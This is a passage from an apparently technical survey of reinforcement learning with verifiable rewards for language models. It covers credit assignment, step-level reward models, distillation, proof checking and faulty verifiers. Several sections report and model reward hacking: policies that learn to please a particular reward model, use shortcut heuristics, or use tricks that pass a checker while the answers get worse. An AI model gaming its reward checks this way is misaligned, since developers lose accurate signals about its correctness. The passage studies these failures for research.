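| 1 in 8 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |

The formula doesn't include the length of the attempt. At a success rate of 1 in 8, an attempt of 100 tokens yields 0.0054 bits per token, and one of 50,000 tokens yields about 0.00001.

The gradient from a single attempt has billions of components but carries at most one bit of new information about the task, because the model wrote the attempt itself and only the reward comes from outside. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and puts the useful information from k attempts at k times H(p), or at most 8 bits for a group of eight. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) gives a lower maximum of log₂(k+1), about 3.2 bits for eight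 attempts. This lower figure covers only the number of successes, which has nine possible values, while the higher one also includes which attempts succeeded.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the one-bit limit to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model has 671 billion parameters, and its 5.3 million training attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 660 kilobytes. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage for every token of its training text.

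### Why can so few bits do so much?

The bound limits how much information each attempt reveals, but not how useful that information is. Suppose a developer uses a verifier to pick the best of eight finished models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that this choice conveys at most 3 bits, yet it may separate a perfect model from a useless one.

Morris and colleagues tested how small a useful update can be. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. With GRPO, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers on written solutions reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and fine-tuning 84%. They argue that fine-tuning does worse because it has to store every detail of a written solution, including the many that don't affect whether the answer is right, while a reward is linked only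 to the details that matter.

The gain probably overstates how much training 26 bytes of parameters can improve reasoning. In another of the paper's set-ups, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so much of the improvement may have come from adapting to the prompt or format. Harder tests are a better measure. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

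*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, makes a similar argument about pre-training. Predicting every word of a text provides a lot of information, but most of it has little to do with solving a particular task. The essay also cites the weaker results of training a model to imitate its own successes as evidence that the reward is a cleaner signal. That evidence is mixed, since Xiong and colleagues found that imitation with fresh attempts came within a point of GRPO.

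The shortage of information matters when a model rarely succeeds. The essay *bits per sample* gives the example of completing "The sky is". If an untrained model gives "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000, seeing the right word supplies 16.6 bits. Guessing a word and learning whether it was right supplies 0.0002 bits on average. Pre-training therefore has to bring the model to a reasonable success rate before outcome rewards can teach it much.

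### Steering problems towards a 50% success rate

GRPO's filter already ignores groups in which every attempt has the same result. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, also try to improve the lopsided groups that remain. Their method, Prefix Sampling, changes where the next attempts begin:

- If one or two of eight attempts succeed, the new attempts start with the opening part of a successful one.
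- If six or seven succeed, they start with the opening part of a failed one.
- A controller lengthens or shortens the borrowed part until about half of the new attempts succeed.

The update leaves out the borrowed tokens, so the policy learns only from what it has just written. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing bugs in real software, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. Its best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary method.

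Making easy problems harder seems to have mattered more than making hard ones easier. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, training was 1.13 times as fast with only successful openings and 1.92 times as fast with both successful and failed ones. Failed openings may also give the policy practice in recovering from mistakes. The exact speed-ups are uncertain because the published scores average repeated tests of each model, but not repeated training runs.

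### The same advantage for every token

Choosing better problems makes each reward more informative, but the reward still doesn't show which part of an attempt caused the result. Working this out is called credit assignment. Suppose a model is asked for the area of a rectangle that is 3 cm longer than it is wide and has a perimeter of 26 cm. The rectangle is 5 cm by 8 cm, so the answer is 40 square centimetres. Two of eight attempts get this right, and one of the failures goes as follows. The chances of success are invented and start at 25%.

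| Step | Sound? | GRPO advantage | Chance of a correct answer afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Let the width be w and the length w + 3 | yes | −0.58 | 25% | 0 |
| 2. The perimeter gives 2(2w + 3) = 26 | yes | −0.58 | 50% | +25 |
| 3. So 2w + 3 = 13 | yes | −0.58 | 60% | +10 |
| 4. So 2w = 16, and w = 8 | no | −0.58 | 5% | −55 |
| 5. The area is 8 × 11 = 88 | follows from step 4 | −0.58 | 0% | −5 |

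GRPO penalises the three sound steps exactly as much as the mistake in step 4. Conversely, if another attempt includes the mistake 2w = 16 but then corrects it and ends with 40, every token gets an advantage of +1.73, including those of the mistake.

These errors partly cancel over many attempts. If all eight attempts begin with the same three steps, the positive and negative advantages on those steps cancel (apart from any effect of dividing by length). If the mistake in step 4 occurs only in failed attempts, its penalties add up, so GRPO can be used to detect it statistically. But long attempts rarely share the same wording, and they differ in thousands of choices as well as in the result, so it may take many attempts to separate a harmful step from a harmless one.

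### Training a model to score the steps

A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one with human labels. People marked steps in solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

Lightman and colleagues then used the model trained on step labels to choose among many attempts at each problem, and it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts to choose from, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 61.3% for majority voting. The two trained models learned from different data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment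 that kept the data the same. The researchers did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results show that step labels help in selecting a solution, which is easier than giving that model a reward it can't exploit.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labels with sampling. To label a step, a model continues the solution from that point eight times. The step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. They trained a process reward model on these labels and used its scores as rewards in PPO:

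| Method, starting from the same Mistral-7B model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with a learned outcome reward | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with step rewards | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards added about two points to what outcome rewards achieved. But both kinds of reward came from learned models, so the comparison doesn't show that step rewards would beat an exact answer check.

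The labels also measure whether the model can still reach the answer from a step, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. In the rectangle example, the model recovers from the mistake in step 4 in 5% of continuations. With eight continuations, there is a 34% chance that at least one succeeds and the mistake gets a good label. On a very hard problem, the model might also succeed only 5% of the time from a correct step, which would then get a bad label 66% of the time.

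### What happens when a policy trains against the step scores?

DeepSeek's developers saw a risk that process rewards would be exploited, the same risk that had put them off learned reward models for reasoning. They also found process rewards difficult to apply, because general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps and automatic labels were not good enough. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a related objection, that a process reward model brings back the weakness that checking the answer had removed. It proposes checking steps with a program instead, which requires the model to work in a form that a program can check.

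In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to maximise the product of its step scores instead of the verifier's reward. It scored 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. During a run on hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the number of correct answers barely changed. The process reward model used in training gave the responses an average score of 0.51, but a different one gave them 0.03. The policy had learned to write in a style that scored well with the particular reward model it was trained on. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, accuracy fell by less than a point, so the damage varies greatly between models.

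VeriGate limits this risk by using step scores only when every attempt in a group fails, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. In all other groups, the verifier alone determines the update. Entire groups often fail. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model had no correct attempt on 41.7% of the MATH problems, and an epoch of GRPO reduced this only to 39.3%.

The paper reports average relative gains over GRPO of 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. Much of the 12% comes from solving three AIME questions instead of two. The average scores across the six tests rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. With the smaller model, Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, did better than VeriGate on MATH-500, at 44.4% to 41.6%.

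Another weakness of VeriGate's formula is that it can favor early steps over equally good later ones. It credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, then subtracts the group's average. If every attempt has five steps that each score 0.8, the totals fall from 4.0 for the first step to 0.8 for the last, so early steps get positive advantages and late steps get negative ones. Agrawal and colleagues still got better results with the sums than without them.

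### Measuring a step by continuing from it

VinePPO, a method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, needs no learned judge. According to *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it estimates the value of intermediate positions by sampling additional continuations. The policy continues from the end of each step several times, the verifier checks the answers, and the share of correct answers estimates the chance of success from that point. A step's advantage is the change in this chance, as in the last column of the rectangle example. Steps 2 and 3 get a positive advantage even though the attempt fails, and step 4 gets a large negative one.

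Using continuations avoids the problem that *SPPO* reported for PPO, whose value model could hardly distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones until near the end. Continuations measure the current policy directly, and the verifier is as reliable in the middle of an attempt as at the end.

However, the method takes much more computation. Running eight continuations from each of five steps adds 40 partial attempts to the original one. Even then, small differences are hard to detect. The standard error of the change at step 3 is about 25 percentage points, so the true gain of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from noise, but the 55-point drop at step 4 would usually stand out. The trainer also has to be able to restart from the middle of an attempt, which is easy with text but harder for an agent that has already changed files or sent commands.

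### Giving some tokens more weight

Another group of methods keeps the outcome reward and redistributes it within an attempt. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) hide one token at a time and measure how much the model's probabilities for its final answer change. Tokens with a large effect get more of the advantage and the others get less, while the total stays the same. Hiding each token requires a separate pass through the model, so the researchers also developed a version that estimates all the effects from a single gradient computation.

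With Qwen2.5-7B, the average of several mathematics scores was 51.3 under GRPO, 53.7 with the full method and 53.2 with the faster one. Random token weights gave 51.1, so the gain came from choosing the right tokens and not just from treating them unequally.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) chooses tokens by entropy. It proves that the next token's average information about the outcome can't exceed its entropy. If the model is 99% sure of the next token and has one alternative, that limit is 0.08 bits. Routine algebra and punctuation therefore can't deserve much credit on average, but an uncertain choice between two approaches might.

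When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the low-entropy tokens of successful attempts, it took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same AIME 2024 accuracy as when they trained it on only the high-entropy tokens, where the model was less certain. Their full method, which gives uncertain tokens more weight, averaged 48.6% on six tests, compared with 43.8% for GRPO and 47.2% for DAPO. DAPO therefore achieved most of the improvement over GRPO without the new weights.

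Neither method changes the sign of the advantage, so in a failed attempt both still penalise every token they give any weight, including correct ones. Setting up the equation in step 2 of the rectangle problem strongly affects the final answer, so the method of Li and colleagues might penalise it more than GRPO does. Both methods require little beyond an outcome reward and some extra computation, but they concentrate the reward on influential or uncertain tokens without checking which of them were right.

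### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gives each token its own positive or negative signal. The student model writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher computes how probable it finds each token the student chose. In the version that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the advantage of a token is

A = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gives it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.69. The student learns from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, and gets feedback on every token, as in supervised fine-tuning.

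One example question is how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treats it as ordinary arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher's scores most strongly penalise the tokens that begin the misguided calculation. The wrong final answer, which is the only part an outcome reward is based on, gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from the text before it.

Thinking Machines measured the difference by training Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning and then using the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's AIME accuracy in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. Shorter attempts and smaller batches also saved computation, so the total fell by a factor of 50 to 100. The Qwen team reported a similar advantage from a much larger teacher:

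| Training of the same student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating a teacher's solutions | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

These savings don't account for what it takes to create the teacher. Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to research, where most of the effort goes into finding a result that is then much easier to teach. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, reach a similar conclusion for cases where checked problems are scarce. They recommend outcome rewards for models that can explore and discover better behaviour, and a teacher's scores for passing that behaviour on to smaller models.

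On-policy distillation needs no answer key, but it needs a capable teacher whose token probabilities are available. The student must also be able to produce text roughly like the teacher's, so developers often first fine-tune it on the teacher's solutions. The teacher may give a plausible mistake a high probability, or a correct but unusual solution a low one. One safeguard is to add the outcome reward to the teacher's signal, an option LMSYS (2026) has built into its training software.

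### Merging specialists into one model

On-policy distillation also merges separately trained specialists into one student in models such as DeepSeek V4. Lambert traces this use of several teachers to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists Nemotron 3 Ultra among the later models that used it.

The specialists begin as copies of one shared model, so developers could also average their parameters. Averaging takes much less computation, but it often destroys what the specialists learned. The vendor VESSL AI quotes a comparison from the paper that introduced the distillation method, in which simple averaging scored 0.328 on one task, a more careful way of combining the parameters scored 0.857, and distillation scored 0.937. With distillation, developers can use outcome rewards where answers are checkable and still produce one model, but they must first train and run all the teachers.

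### Learning from written feedback

Testing a failed program often reveals more than a reward of 0 does. The number of tests passed out of 10 has 11 possible values, so it carries up to 3.5 bits, and an error message may identify the line that failed. An ordinary outcome reward discards this information.

Self-distillation can use such feedback without a stronger teacher. The model first attempts the problem, and a copy of it with extra information in its prompt then scores each token of the attempt. In on-policy self-distillation, the method of *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the extra information is a reference solution. Other versions use feedback from the task, such as an error message. If the message shows that a list was empty, the copy may give a lower probability to the line that reads the list's first element, and training then makes the model less likely to write that line.

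The extra information is available only during training, so the student has to learn to work without it. The model must also be able to use the feedback to trace a failure to its cause. A weak model may change its probabilities for the wrong tokens, and a reference solution may lead the model to penalise a valid alternative.

Chen and colleagues use written feedback more cautiously. After a single attempt at a problem, their model computes each token's probability twice, once given only the preceding text and once also given the rest of the attempt and a short report of the result. The more the two probabilities differ, the more weight the token gets. The verifier's reward, minus the average of earlier rewards, still determines whether the update is positive or negative, so a misleading report can't turn a penalty into a reward.

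They compared this single-attempt method with GRPO, which used groups of eight attempts, by training Qwen3-8B for 100 steps with each. The new method was 1.21 times as fast on mathematics, 1.46 times as fast on programming and 2.30 times as fast on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. On ALFWorld, 49% of GRPO's recorded gradients were zero, and none of the new method's were. Accuracy was similar overall, with the new method ahead on mathematics and GRPO ahead on the other two. Each result comes from one training run.

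## Does a correct final answer mean that the reasoning was correct?

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, quote a model that correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get 12. The answer is right, so an outcome reward scores this attempt as highly as a sound solution. *Checking the Checkers* points out that such an attempt is a false positive if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning.

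### Similar accuracy, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. One version imitated human-written solutions. Another learned only from final answers, by sampling 96 attempts per problem and fine-tuning on those with correct final answers, as in *STaR*. For each version, annotators looked for mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers.

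| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers only | learned reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from a learned reward model | learned reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two versions were about equally accurate, but flawed reasoning was more common in the one trained on answers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both annotators found it, and rises to 31.7% if one annotator is enough. When the researchers applied answer-only training to the model already trained to imitate human solutions, the share of flawed solutions barely changed.

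The last row is surprising because that reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct. Yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps more often lead to good results.

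### Why might rewarding answers favour sound reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. Let α be the probability that an attempt with sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the same probability for an attempt with unsound reasoning. Their theorem assumes that α > β, which they call the Logic Prior, and that the group of attempts is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

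If a share c of the attempts reason soundly, the overall success rate is p = cα + (1−c)β. Putting this into GRPO's formula for the advantage gives the average for each kind of attempt:

A(sound) = (1−c)(α−β) / √(p(1−p))

A(unsound) = −c(α−β) / √(p(1−p))

Sound reasoning therefore has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one, even though the verifier checks only the answer. For example, if 30% of attempts use sound reasoning and reach the correct answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 20% of the time, the overall success rate is 41%. The average advantage is then +1.00 for sound attempts and −0.43 for unsound ones.

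These are only averages. In the same example, about a third of the correct answers come from unsound attempts, and each of them gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as a sound solution. One kind of unsound reasoning can also do much better than the average. A shortcut that gives the right answer 95% of the time would have an average advantage of +1.10, which is higher than that of sound reasoning. If only 1% of attempts use it at first, β stays low and the theorem's condition holds. But training makes the shortcut more common, so β rises and may eventually exceed α.

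Training also stops correcting flawed reasoning once nearly all answers are right, because a group of attempts produces no update when all of them are correct. Wen and colleagues observed this when they reproduced DAPO's training on a 32-billion-parameter model. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time. On those questions, a median of about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

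### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues also propose CoT-pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The estimate uses the pass@k formula, but c, the number of correct attempts, excludes those with flawed reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from a later version of R1, judged each solution several times.

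On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model again caught up with the trained one under ordinary pass@k as k increased. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k up to 1,024, especially on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, which the base model could already solve with sound reasoning given enough attempts. The trained model showed no gain on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems were all mathematical and had whole-number answers.

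The result depends on a fairly small judge model, which might reject a terse but valid solution from the base model. To check this, Wen and colleagues read cases in which the judge had rejected every solution that reached the correct answer to a problem, and they agreed with the judge's objections. Yue and colleagues had read solutions and found little difference between base and trained models, but they had only six clear cases on AIME 2024, so their finding is weak evidence against this larger comparison.

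In another experiment, Wen and colleagues measured the quality of attempts by how accurate a model became after training on them, instead of by the judge's verdict. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on attempts from different stages of reinforcement learning. Attempts from later stages produced more accurate copies, and a copy trained on the finished model's attempts roughly matched that model's single-attempt accuracy. This was true even of attempts that the judge had marked as flawed, so many of them probably contained mostly useful reasoning.

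### When a shortcut is enough

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) chose two tasks in which a program can check more than the final number. In activity scheduling, the model picks the largest set of activities that don't overlap. In the longest increasing subsequence task, it picks the longest series of rising values from a list, without changing their order. From 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the best choice is the last three values, so the answer is 3. Every problem had exactly one best selection, and the model had to give both the selection and its size.

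The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, at first rewarding it only for giving the correct size of the selection. On scheduling, the selections themselves improved too. A majority vote among 256 attempts gave the right size 68% of the time, up from about 24%, and the exact selection 34% of the time, up from 0.4%. On subsequences, the model got better at giving the size but not at finding the selection. After a few updates, it had stopped writing out its reasoning and only stated an answer.

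Alam and Rastogi conclude that the model had learned superficial heuristics for subsequences. They also predicted its answers from simple features of each list, such as the longest unbroken run of rising values. These features explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the base model's. This is weaker evidence than the model's failure to name the right values, because the features included approximate solutions to the problem and so would also predict a perfect solver's answers well.

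Rewarding the exact selection raised majority-vote accuracy from about 8% to 42% on subsequences and from 34% to 72% on schedules. Even then, a correct result didn't show that the model had followed the method it wrote down. The standard scheduling method starts by sorting the activities by finishing time. The model's responses often began with a supposedly sorted list, but that list was correct only about 2% of the time.

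The proper method probably takes less work for scheduling than for subsequences. Scheduling needs one sort and one pass through the list, while the usual method for subsequences needs a separate result for every row. If a rough estimate of the size is often right and takes far less reasoning, an answer-only reward does little to favor the full calculation.

Lucky guesses also earn the reward. This related problem is far more serious for multiple-choice questions than for AIME, where each question has 1,000 possible answers.

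Some tasks may not need written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability hardly changes, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. After they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of them. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model without the question, to test whether the reasoning alone pointed to an answer. On 17 tasks, it did so less often after training.

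Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning generally worked about as well or better. A small amount of fine-tuning on good solutions before reinforcement learning improved both measures. Adding the two measures to the reward also improved them and kept accuracy about the same.

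### Rewarding the derivation as well

A more direct remedy is to reward only solutions with both a correct answer and a sound derivation. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that 17% of the model responses collected for college-level science and engineering problems had a correct answer but a flawed derivation. In one illustration, a model calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which is also the correct area.

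Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. When the verifier had to approve the derivation as well as the answer, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 37.1%, compared with 28.9% when it checked only the answer. The average over seven tests rose from 43.2% to 47.1%, but accuracy on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

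The verifier gave the right verdict on only 46% of the lucky guesses in the researchers' benchmark. That figure understates its accuracy on ordinary solutions, because the benchmark contains only responses on which the same model had given inconsistent verdicts. Even a partly reliable check of the derivation can apparently help. Rewarding individual steps, a remedy for poor credit assignment, doesn't guarantee a sound argument either. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small model trained only on step rewards often wrote steps that were plausible alone but contradicted each other.

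### Proofs have no final answer to match

When the task is to prove a statement, the problem states the conclusion, so only the argument can earn credit. In 2025, models that did well on AIME did badly on proof problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six proof problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad, each worth seven points. Experts graded four attempts per problem. The researchers also tried language models as graders, giving them a marking scheme and a correct solution.

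| Model | Human graders, out of 42 | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |

The best model got 30% of the points, and seven of the 11 got less than 5%. The original R1, which had solved 79.8% of AIME 2024, was one of those seven. Olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the models' weakness at rigorous argument explains only part of the gap.

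Some of the mistakes looked like habits from training on final answers. Models checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which is often enough to find a number but doesn't prove anything. They also almost always claimed to have solved the problem. One problem asked for all positive integers k with a certain property. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, then put only 2 in a box, apparently because it treated the problem as having a single final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute the habit of boxing answers to training methods such as GRPO, but they did not compare models trained with and without them.

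### Training a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek's Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that final-answer rewards are not enough, because a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning and many theorems have no final answer to compare. They add that models trained with these rewards are poor at judging proofs and often accept ones with obvious errors.

They therefore trained a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. Experts scored model-written proofs of competition problems as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier wrote a list of problems with each proof and then a score s′. If the expert's score was s, it earned

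1 − |s′ − s|

This reward had the same weakness as any other outcome reward, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while listing mistakes that the proof did not contain. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the listed mistakes were real and supported the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The verifier's scores on held-out proofs were no less accurate afterward, and the average rating of its analyses, as given by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

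The next step was to train a proof-writing model with GRPO, using the verifier's score as the reward. The model also had to assess its own proof, with the proof counting for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A flawless proof that the model correctly rated as flawless could earn 1. A fatally flawed proof could earn up to 0.24 if the model rated it as fatally flawed, and nothing if the model rated it as complete. Models in the olympiad test had no such incentive to report failure.

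The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal score. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's grading. The system used a great deal of computation to get these scores. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results show that training with a proof verifier can work well, but we can't tell how much the verifier added because the published results include no version of the model trained only on final answers.

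Grading proofs remains difficult for language models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle errors into correct solutions of the 2025 USA olympiad problems, producing 48 test cases. Two experts gave scores within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Sampling many judgements and spending more computation on uncertain cases improved the grading.

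### What changes when Lean checks the proof?

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. A training program can turn this into an ordinary outcome reward, 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it doesn't. The reward then depends on the whole argument instead of only the final answer, so a model can't earn it with a lucky guess. The trainer needs neither a reference proof nor a learned judge.

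Lean rejects an otherwise valid proof if it contains one small error. The model must also write in a formal language, and early systems needed a lot of computation. According to Shao and colleagues, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO with formal proofs, and Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems in 2025.

Machine-checked proofs now extend far beyond competitions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents an AI-generated proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of it. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), from the company Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the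 work exposed errors in it, most of them minor. These results reflect many advances besides outcome rewards, but they show that formal checking can handle arguments too long for any one person to verify.

Lean doesn't check the informal reasoning a model writes alongside a formal proof. *VeriLogic* (2026), which trains models on logic problems, has separate rewards for a correct verdict and for a proof that passes a check, so a correct verdict with a failed proof earns only the first reward. But the checks don't cover every step the model writes in ordinary language, so a valid proof can still come with a misleading explanation.

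Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. A formal version of the olympiad problem about finding all k with a certain property might require a set S and a proof that S contains exactly the numbers with that property. A model could then define S as "the numbers with the property" and prove the claim in one line, without working out that these are the even numbers. Small details of a definition can also change what a statement means. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied directly from a textbook may mean something different. Someone who understands the problem still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

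## What happens when the checker is wrong or there is no answer key?

A checker can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Rule-based checkers mostly reject correct answers, often because of notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem where the answer key had −4ni and the model wrote −4in. The two are equal, but the checker treated them as different.

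Learned reward models are more likely to accept wrong answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of checker on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| More flexible rule | 68.4% | 0% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
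| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

### Why is it worse to accept wrong answers?

A checker that rejects correct answers mainly slows learning. If it accepts fractions but not decimals, the policy learns to write fractions, and its answers are as correct as before. If the checker rejects every attempt at a problem, a policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from it.

A checker that accepts wrong answers can undo what the model has learned. Suppose a policy reasons through a problem in 99% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right. In the other 1%, it uses a trick that gives a wrong answer but always passes the checker. If each round of training fits the policy to its accepted attempts without improving its reasoning, the odds of using the trick grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, per round.

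| Rounds of training | Attempts using the trick | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
| 9 | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 18 | 99% | 99.6% | 0.6% |

The trick spreads because it passes the checker more reliably than anything else the policy tries. Even if the policy got 90% of its ordinary attempts right, the odds of using the trick would still grow, though only by a factor of 1.11 per round.

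### When does reward rise while correctness falls?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out the general conditions in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They cite a real case, reported by Helff and colleagues, in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After training, the models often listed the label of each example instead, and the verifier accepted these answers.

Their analysis assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Every accepted response is then either correct or a "hack", a wrong response that passes. Let p be the probability that a response passes and q the share of hacks among those that pass. The expected reward is p, and the probability of a correct response is p(1−q). Training raises p, but correctness falls whenever

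p × (growth rate of q) > (1−q) × (growth rate of p)

Suppose 30% of responses are hacks (q) and 50% of the rest are correct (p), so 35% of all responses are correct. If p rises by one point and q by two, the higher pass rate adds 0.7 points of correct responses, but the extra hacks remove 1 point. The share of correct responses therefore falls even though the reward rises.

To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues compare the average gradients of the log-probability for correct responses (s_G), hacks (s_H) and rejected responses (s_N). The share of hacks grows exactly when

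(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

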